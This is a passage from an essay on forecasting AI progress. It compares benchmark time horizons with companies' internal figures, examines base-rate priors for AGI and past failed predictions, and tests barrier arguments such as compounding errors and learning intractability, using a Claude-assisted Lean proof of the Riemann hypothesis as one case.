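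Ordinary jobs are messier than anything in that study. Lee notes that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that goals shift. Sometimes colleagues can't agree on whether the job was done well. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that require judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

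Todd suggests that people could get around part of the difficulty by splitting a project of several years, such as a PhD thesis, into pieces that take weeks, and supervising AI systems that do the pieces. This would make AI useful well before it could do such a project alone. But people would still do the parts that require the most judgment, so this is a different milestone from AI completing the project unaided.

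### Thirty-three times too high?

The strongest recent evidence on the gap between benchmarks and jobs comes from the AI companies themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

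To get these ratios, Naam converts a model's ECI score into an 80% time horizon on METR's scale and divides it by the length of internal task that agents complete 80% of the time. He also does this with a reconstruction of the whole frontier on 1 September, which has an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the models' converted horizons are 6 to 7 hours. Using the frontier instead of the matching model makes the gap about four times as large.

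The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the agents' unaided success rates for two lengths of task. Fitting a METR-style curve to these rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives rough horizons for March and October.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
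|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At an 80% success rate, the October estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes. At 50%, press reports give roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, about 18 times OpenAI's internal figure of 2.2 hours. That gap is smaller than the one at 80% but still large.

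The gap may be inflated. Naam lists three objections he has received: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and some internal tasks may be impossible. A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the gap to the frontier, but not the 33-fold gap, which concerns OpenAI's own model. Impossible tasks matter more. If nobody could have completed 15% of the assignments as given, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the 33-fold gap.

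How people count human time could matter even more. METR's times mostly come from people who don't know the code. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, the same job would count as much shorter, perhaps by the factor of 5 to 18 that METR found between contractors and maintainers. That could account for most of the 33. But a company deciding whether to give a project to AI cares how long its own staff would take, so for this purpose Naam's comparison is more relevant and METR's horizon is too generous.

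A constant gap would only delay the milestone. With a doubling time of 110 days, closing a factor of 33 takes about five doublings, or a year and a half. More worryingly, Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

The table supports him at 80% but not clearly at 50%. Between March and October, the estimated 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, but the 80% horizon doubled only about every 19 months. Success on long tasks rose a lot while reliability on short tasks hardly improved, so the curve became flatter. If both trends continued, OpenAI's agents would complete half of all 160-hour tasks in spring 2029, but 80% of them only in about 2041. A test in which engineers must accept at least eight of ten month-long projects requires the 80% success rate.

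The 2041 date is not a serious forecast, because each trend has only two points and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the models improved faster than the figures show. Still, the twelve-year difference is a good reason to state the success rate in any forecast about real projects.

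Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write software for running and serving models. Between August and October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. Month-long software projects resemble the kinds of work they did badly.

Under supervision, the same systems can do much longer jobs. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI at one company can therefore have a horizon of minutes when it must succeed 80% of the time without help, and a horizon of days when people direct the work.

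### "5000 times more capable"

Some published forecasts don't name a capability. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expect AI in 2030 to be about "5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. They get these numbers by extending METR's 80% time horizon, assuming it doubles every seven months. At that rate it doubles twelve times in seven years, which multiplies it by about 4,000, so the arithmetic is fine.

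But "5000 times more capable" only has meaning as a statement about the length of tasks, since nobody could check whether one system is 5000 times as capable as another in general. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at about 25 minutes when it came out, and 200 times that is 83 hours. The forecast is therefore that AI will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person about two working weeks, and someone could check that.

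A different measure gives a very different multiple. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 1.60, and their trend line reaches about 5.3 in spring 2030, which would make AI 3.3 times as capable as GPT-4. This ratio is just as meaningless, because the zero on their scale is the difficulty of one old test, and choosing another test would change it. O'Neill and colleagues also say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks, and that caveat matters more than the multiple.

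### What current systems cannot do at all

Forecasters can also expect too little from AI if they look only at what it can already do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks at which AI has some minimal competence. For tasks AI can't do at all, he thinks forecasters should instead estimate the difficulty from first principles, using what we know about the brain and about the available compute and data.

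His best evidence is how earlier forecasts turned out. In a 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers would only do what a programmer could specify in rules. Neural networks then learned tasks nobody could write rules for. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It contained none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images, so someone who extended every row would have missed them all.

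Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of these would be profitable, and multiplied the resulting share by the likely savings. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is "LLMs, but better". The estimate leaves out every task that language models couldn't do in 2024 but may learn to do by 2034.

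His alternative starts from the fact that human brains exist. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a system with human abilities, given a good enough algorithm. Frontier models are already trained with more than that. They also have enough data for most tasks, so by this reasoning they lack only the algorithm. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that it used fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

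Erdil then assumes that the compute needed to find such an algorithm could be anything between what people have already used, 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, with every power of ten equally likely. If total compute grows by a factor of 10ᵏ from a starting point of 10ˢ, the chance of finding the algorithm is

P = k / (45 − s)

He expects a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade, so k is 3. With s at 30 the chance is 3/15, or 20%, and with s at 26 it is 3/19, or 16%. He halves the 20% because the model might be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute to train and run it.

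The result depends little on the starting point and more on the other assumptions. A thousandfold increase in under five years requires compute to grow about fourfold a year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, as world AI capacity has recently, the increase would be about a hundredfold and the chance would fall from 20% to 13%. The upper limit is also uncertain. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that observers would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved however hard it was to evolve. Evolution on Earth may have been very lucky, and a typical search might take far more than 10⁴⁵ operations. Raising the limit to 10⁵⁵ lowers the chance to 12%. But researchers may need far fewer operations than evolution because they understand what they are looking for. Lowering the limit to 10⁴⁰ raises the chance to 30%.

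The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and nothing in the data supports that distribution over others. Like the assumption behind Gott's formula, it turns ignorance into a precise probability. The total compute used by AI companies is also a doubtful measure of their search for algorithms, because they use much of it to serve customers and to train models with methods they already have.

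News about AI barely affects Erdil's calculation. The result in 2026 would have been the same whether or not language models had solved open problems in mathematics, because it changes only as time passes. If compute has grown about tenfold since March 2025 and nobody has found the algorithm, two of the three powers of ten before 2030 remain, out of a total of 14 instead of 15. The chance is then 2/14, or about 14%, which halving reduces to 7%.

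The argument is more useful for correcting a forecast of nearly zero than for producing a number. While an AI system scores 0% on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend, and people easily conclude that nothing will change for decades. Erdil also predicted that AI would sooner learn to do tasks where it has plenty of data and humans have no highly efficient algorithm of their own. For example, he expected scientific reasoning to come before perception and movement. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that order, though AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote.

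## Whether "not yet" is evidence for "never"

Some people conclude that AI will never do a task because it has always failed at it, and many of them name no obstacle. Researchers have been trying to build a machine with human-level intelligence since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and they haven't succeeded. The essayist deBoer takes a milder position in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He will believe extreme claims about AI once someone can show him the results. He thinks today's predictions about AI are "very unlikely to come true" because many earlier grand predictions failed, including those about the Human Genome Project.

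If a task were easy, someone would probably have done it by now, so each failure makes it somewhat more likely that the task is very hard or impossible. How much more likely depends on an assumption that people who make this argument rarely state.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if we add one sunrise and one failure to the record.

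For a milestone nobody has reached, failed years take the place of sunrises. After n of them, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that the next m years all fail is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything in between cancels. The chance of success within the next m years is therefore

m / (n + m + 1)

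After 70 years of failure, the formula puts the chance of success in the next ten years at 10/81, or about 12%. That is low, but the same formula gives an even chance of success within 71 years, and no number of failures brings the chance down to zero.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI and found a serious flaw. With no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. The people at Dartmouth in 1956 should then have been 91% sure of AGI by 1966, or 99% sure if they had counted in months instead of years. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast, and people in 1956 could have known this.

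### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, it falls to 1/(N + n) after n failed years, and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice of N for AGI is 300, which makes the chance of success in the next ten years 10/379, or about 2.6%. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI systems work.

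Davidson got the 300 by looking at comparable projects. He lists 11 great achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list includes only successes, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success in a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300. Another comparison is with well-known mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He considers all these comparisons weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

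A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of Davidson's report, calls the method "useless" because there was no clear first trial to which one could assign a sensible probability. A 1 in 300 chance of AGI in 1957 is indeed hard to interpret, but it implies a 19% chance of success within 70 years, and people can judge whether that is plausible.

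Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance in this forecast only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the forecast is low mainly because it started low. Under Laplace's assumption, the same failures lower the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72.

### What counts as an attempt

Calendar years are a poor measure of how hard people have tried. The computer scientist Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls that NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about 40-fold in its first seven years and then halved within five. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, but those more than fifty years are not evidence about whether people can reach it, because for most of that time nobody was paying to go.

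Effort in AI has grown unusually fast, so Davidson also counts trials by research, with each 1% increase in all the AI research done so far as one trial. If AI research grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, this method would give the same forecast as counting years. But the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. At that rate, one year contains about as many trials as 2.5 years of 4.3% growth. The past 70 years then count as 174 and the next ten as 25, which raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 2.6% to 5.0%.

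He also counts trials by the compute of the largest training run. Under his middle assumption, each tenfold increase counts as much as about 11 ordinary years. His starting point is the amount of compute a dollar could buy in 1956. If the largest runs now take around 10²⁷ operations, compute has grown by about 21 powers of ten since then. By this method, another thousandfold increase over the next ten years would give a 6% chance of AGI, and a millionfold increase would give 11%. A millionfold increase would require compute to quadruple every year until 2036, which is unlikely given the limits on money and electricity.

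Davidson's own 2021 estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research and 15% when counting compute. The compute estimate is higher partly because he gave half the weight to a count that starts much later, around the time when computers as powerful as a brain became affordable. On that view, earlier failures are weak evidence, because even someone with the right algorithm would have had no machine to run it on. His combined estimate was 8%, and he calculated that it would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

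### Allowing for impossibility

So far the formulas have assumed that success is possible. Suppose instead that someone in 1956 gave AGI a 10% chance of being impossible, which is odds of 1 to 9. Seventy straight failures were certain if AGI is impossible, but under Laplace's assumption they had only a 1/71 chance if it is possible. The failures therefore multiply the odds of impossibility by 71. The new odds are 71 to 9, which is a probability of about 89%.

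If AGI is possible and had a 1 in 300 chance of being achieved in the first year, there was still an 81% chance of 70 years of failure. Those failures raise the odds that AGI is impossible to only 1.23 to 9, a probability of 12%.

The table repeats the calculation for other first-year chances. The second and third columns assume that AGI is possible, and the last allows for the chance that it isn't.

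| First-year chance | Chance of success within 70 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the next 10 years, if possible | Chance that it is impossible, up from 10% | Chance in the next 10 years, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 12.3% | 89% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 50 | 59% | 7.8% | 21% | 6.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 5.6% | 16% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 19% | 2.6% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.9% | 11% | 0.8% |

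Not having reached a milestone is evidence that it will never be reached only to the extent that success was expected by now. Someone who was 99% sure of AGI by 2026 has a lot to explain, and one possible explanation is that AGI is impossible. The delay is little evidence of impossibility for someone who expected AGI to take centuries, since they have seen roughly what they expected. This is a problem for many sceptics, because if they say the optimists of 1956 were foolish to expect quick success, they can't also treat the lack of it as strong evidence that AGI is impossible.

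The last column also shows that a more optimistic starting assumption can lead to a less optimistic forecast. Laplace's assumption gives a lower overall chance than 1 in 300 does, because it makes the failures more surprising. Davidson found the same pattern and took it as a reason to reject first-year chances above 1 in 20, since they make a few decades of failure look like near-proof of impossibility.

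A narrower claim, such as that language models of the present kind can never reach AGI, can start from a higher prior. Suppose someone gives this claim a 50% chance of being true and, if it is false, gives the models a 1 in 20 chance of reaching AGI in the first year. Eight years without success would raise the 50% to 59%. Anyone much more confident than that needs a reason besides those eight years.

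### Two defaults that clash

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses Lindy's rule as its default. Rapid progress has lasted seven years, so the rule gives a median estimate of seven more. But the absence of human-level AI has lasted seventy years, so a sceptic can use the same rule against him to estimate a median of seventy more. The sceptic's version is nearly the same as Laplace's rule and gives a 12.5% chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years.

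Whether the two predictions conflict depends on how much more progress the milestone requires. If seven more years would be enough, the first prediction implies at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2033, while the second implies 9%. If it would take thirty years, the first implies only a 19% chance that the trend lasts long enough, while the second implies a 30% chance of reaching the milestone in that time, so the sceptical prediction becomes the more optimistic one. The two agree, at 24%, if the milestone is about 22 years of progress away, but neither record shows how far away it is.

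Another default comes from a commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, who points out that more people think about AI timelines as AI approaches. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, at least half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a typical one should expect AGI soon. But enthusiasts in earlier AI booms would have been wrong to reason this way. Davidson's 1 in 300 implies a median wait of 369 more years after the seventy so far. Like Caves, he distrusts the simple rule because we usually know something about a thing's lifetime beforehand.

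Schubert doubts that caution still favours long timelines. The failure count illustrates why, because it treats 1996 and 2025 alike, as years in which AGI did not arrive, although the AI systems of those years were very different. Davidson says his method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. The time horizon is an imperfect measure of this kind for month-long software projects, and a count of failed years leaves it out. The count is more useful for AGI, which has no agreed scale, but only as a starting point.

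### Promises that failed

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon later predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, which also failed to happen. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s Marvin Minsky predicted that "from three to eight years" later a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car.

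Later promises had more working technology behind them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did learn to read some kinds of scan very well, but ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Also in 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen.

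People were right to discount these forecasts, and the record is a good reason to distrust confident dates from enthusiasts today. It is much weaker evidence for "never", because the predicted achievements came late. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Their other prediction, about the theorem, took longer still, unless one counts some specialised results from the 1990s. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Someone who concluded in 1968 that computers would never play championship chess would have been more wrong than Simon and Newell.

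### Denials that failed

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in a 2020 paper that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they claimed that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented the same year, added two-digit numbers almost without error when shown a few examples. This result refutes their claim about arithmetic, but not their main claim, since people still disagree about whether correct answers show that a model understands.

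Yann LeCun gave a similar example in a 2022 interview. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object. By then, models could have learned the answer from the interview itself, but they also handled many variations on the example.

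The same summer, Scott Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator could draw scenes with several specified relations, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. Models at the time mixed up which object went where. Alexander claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and won in 2025. The bet had agreed prompts and a deadline, which most denials lack, so both sides could accept the result.

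Carlini includes himself among those who were wrong, because around 2021 he was confident that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, he listed four limits that people still proposed for language models. He thought three were already partly broken. The fourth was an inability to generate new knowledge, which he thought might be the last barrier but found hard to define.

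Mathematics has since become the best test of that fourth limit. In March 2025, leading models earned less than 5% of the points on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. By July, models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In December, a Swiss mathematician said GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, though peer review was still pending (The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). thezvi's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026.

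### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It states exactly where a certain function can equal zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had defined the hypothesis before Alpöge's work, and two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification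 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents one such check at MIT, which covered all 175,187 files and found no hidden assumptions.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing is weak evidence of whether the proof is right, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

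A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis has clearly contributed new knowledge, so the fourth limit on Carlini's list has been overcome like the others, at least in mathematics. But the model had a human collaborator, Alpöge, who chose the approach and built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement. He says that Claude supplied the crucial steps and "far outpaced me" near the end, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He also admits that he doesn't yet fully understand Claude's part. A machine-written draft of the whole argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, thezvi reports, which may help people to understand it.

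After 166 failed years, Laplace's rule would have given a 0.6% chance of a proof in the next year. That chance is so low partly because counting years again overstates the effort. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that many experts spent little time on the problem because they saw no clear way to attack it. None of them had a collaborator like Claude, either. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks.

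### What such lists can show

Anyone can compile a long list of failed promises or failed denials, but neither list shows how often such claims fail. Someone who makes thirty denials and is right nine times out of ten will leave critics about three failures to quote. Many of the lists also come from opponents. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, with every new GPT since 2019, that AI would get much smarter. Even if he is right about Pinker, he picked Pinker because of those doubts.

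The only way to settle a prediction that AI will never do something is for AI to do it, so every settled prediction of this kind was wrong. It is fairer to look at predictions that AI won't do something by a given date, and some of those have held up. In 2017, one of Yudkowsky's panellists doubted that a robot would be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes within two years, and none could. Well-known AI failures are also unusually likely to be fixed, because developers read about them and train their models to handle them.

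Both sides change their criteria. Winograd schemas, which are sentences with ambiguous pronouns, were supposed to require common sense. By 2019 the best models got about 90% of them right, and many researchers decided that the test had been easier than they thought. That may well be true, since a machine can pass a test in ways its designers didn't foresee. But anyone who says so should also admit that they misjudged what the task required, and trust their next such judgment less. Optimists change their criteria when they promise cars that drive anywhere and then count a taxi service in certain cities as success. Carlini's remedy is to commit in advance to a specific model achievement that would change one's mind.

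When several claims that neural networks can't do something have proved wrong, the next one deserves less trust if it relies on the same reasoning. Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic and LeCun's claim about the table both assumed that text lacks the necessary information, so their failure is a reason to put less trust in a third claim based on that assumption. It isn't evidence against a prediction that companies will run out of money for chips.

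Discrediting an argument that AI will never reach a milestone also doesn't make the milestone likely. If a forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of completing month-long projects by the end of 2028, a worthless argument that it never will should leave the estimate at 60%. Carlini accepts that his own denials failed, but he still expects something fundamental to stop language models from improving exponentially, and admits he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. Expecting an obstacle he can't identify is a good reason for wide margins of error, which is how he uses it, but not for concluding that AI will never reach a milestone.

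The history of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far past failures can justify doubt about a new attempt. Many people had claimed a proof, and all of them had been wrong. In 2018 even Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians alive, presented a five-page proof. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* reported at the time that others quickly found it to be wrong or far from complete. When someone claimed another proof in November 2026, anyone who had heard only of the claim was right to doubt it. A day later, the checkers had accepted the proof, and the earlier failures were no longer a reason to doubt it.

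## Testing an argument that names a barrier

Someone who denies that AI will reach a milestone and names an obstacle has offered what Deutsch asks for, a cause that other people can examine. Some named obstacles are real. Heat did stop clock speeds from rising, about when engineers had warned it would. Others sound just as solid and turn out not to matter. Four questions help to tell them apart:

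1. Would the argument also have ruled out something AI has already done, or human intelligence itself?
2. Does it apply to the systems that companies build, with their tools and their ways of checking work, or only to a simplified model of them?
3. Does the limit take effect below the level that the milestone needs?
4. What observation would show that the argument is wrong?

We can answer all four questions about a good barrier argument. For example, a balloon can't reach the Moon because it rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces, and the air gets thinner with height. The altitude record for a balloon is about 54 km, and the Moon is 384,000 km away. This argument applies to every balloon anyone could build, but not to rockets, which don't need air to hold them up. The limit takes effect at less than a thousandth of the distance to the Moon, and a balloon floating at 1,000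 km would prove the argument wrong.

### The tree and the Moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s on, accused the field of a "first-step fallacy", an idea he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a program that can do a little of what people do is on a continuous path to one that can do all of it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

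Carlini considers a version of this argument with tall towers and hot-air balloons, and says he used to believe it. He replies that physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't reach the Moon, but nobody knows of such a law for language models. Critics have instead proposed limits that they assumed the models could not pass. Carlini adds that even a real physical limit may apply to only one method. Physics rules out a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch, but engineers replaced the tubes with transistors.

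The history of rocketry supports him. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, which is lower than many trees. Anyone who judged by height alone would have put the tree climber ahead. People could tell only from the physics that the rocket, unlike the tree, was a first step towards the Moon. The first-step fallacy is therefore a fair warning to someone who treats any gain as progress towards AGI. It can't show that a particular gain leads nowhere, because the same objection would have applied to Goddard's rocket.

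Dreyfus also named an obstacle, arguing that people rely on bodily skills and a background of common sense that nobody can fully write down as rules. This argument held up well against the AI of his time, which was mostly hand-written rules. It doesn't apply in the same way to neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus recognized the difference, but he doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had a human-like body and human needs. By then he was arguing that the systems lacked an ingredient, which is a different claim and needs its own test.

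### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a formula from his talks in 2023. A model writes one token after another. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance. If e fell to 0.1%, the same problem would appear in answers about ten times as long.

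The formula assumes that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. The last assumption matters most, and it would have ruled out a lot that AI has already done. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. To be right half the time after 20,000 tokens, a model that never recovered from a mistake would need an e below 1 in 28,000. In practice, such models often write a wrong step, detect the error and start again. The first Lean version of the Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines. If each line had had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake that nobody could fix, the chance of a correct proof would have been about 3 in 100 million. But Lean rejects a faulty step, and Alpöge and Claude could then try another.

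If the argument were sound, human life would also be impossible. The enzymes that copy DNA insert a wrong base about once in every 100,000, which would leave over 60,000 mistakes each time a human cell copies its DNA. Proofreading and repair reduce that to a handful.

Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies a similar idea to METR's tasks. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during every minute of work, counted in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

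P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, that makes 93 minutes. METR measured 27.

The table compares Ord's model with the logistic curve that passes through METR's two horizons for Opus 4.5.

| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the curve through METR's figures |
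|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 93% | 79% |
| 72 minutes | 84% | 69% |
| 4.8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours | 6% | 31% |
| 160 hours | 1 in 10 billion | 11% |

The last two rows extend both curves to tasks much longer than most of METR's, so the 11% is an extrapolation, not a measurement. But results on the short tasks already show that a single failure rate doesn't describe this model. It failed more often on them than Ord's formula implies, which is a problem for anyone who needs a reliable agent. On long tasks, the same mismatch suggests that LeCun's formula is too pessimistic.

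A flatter curve doesn't prove that agents correct their mistakes. An agent that always succeeded at half of the tasks of each length and always failed at the other half would score 50% at every length without correcting anything. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, which probably explains part of the pattern.

The effect of correction itself is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent checks every step, catches a mistake with probability c, and then redoes the step. If it never rejects a correct step, the chance that a step ends up wrong is

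e × (1 − c) / (1 − e × c)

which is close to e × (1 − c) when e is small. With e at 1% and no checking, an agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If it catches 90% of its mistakes, it gets through almost 690, and if it catches 99%, about 6,900. Success still falls exponentially with length, but over a distance that depends on the checking.

An agent catches more of its mistakes when the work is easy to check. A compiler or a proof checker catches some kinds of error every time. No comparable tool checks whether a program's design will suit next year's customers, and METR's reviewers found serious faults in code that had passed every automatic test. The argument that compounding errors will limit AI is therefore stronger for long projects that are hard to check than for long projects in general.

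To show that the formula implies a barrier, LeCun would have to show that the rate of uncorrected failures can't fall below some level. A 50% horizon of 160 hours requires a failure rate of 0.43% per hour of human work. By the same formula, Opus 4.5 failed at 13% per hour, and a model with a horizon of a work week fails at 1.7%. The rate has been falling, and nothing in the formula implies that it will stop before 0.43%.

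### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. They claim that finding such a system would take an astronomical amount of time and data, not that one is impossible in principle, since they accept that human thinking is a form of computation.

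They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like, the program has to beat 5% by a margin ε(n). Dr. Ingenia needs only a probability δ(n) of finding such a program. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, but they must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

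Van Rooij and colleagues also give her perfect data, any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Their theorem is that the problem is still intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only like a fixed power of n. To compare a fixed power with exponential growth, if n is 100, then n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproved but widely accepted assumption that a large class of problems, called NP-hard, has no fast solution.

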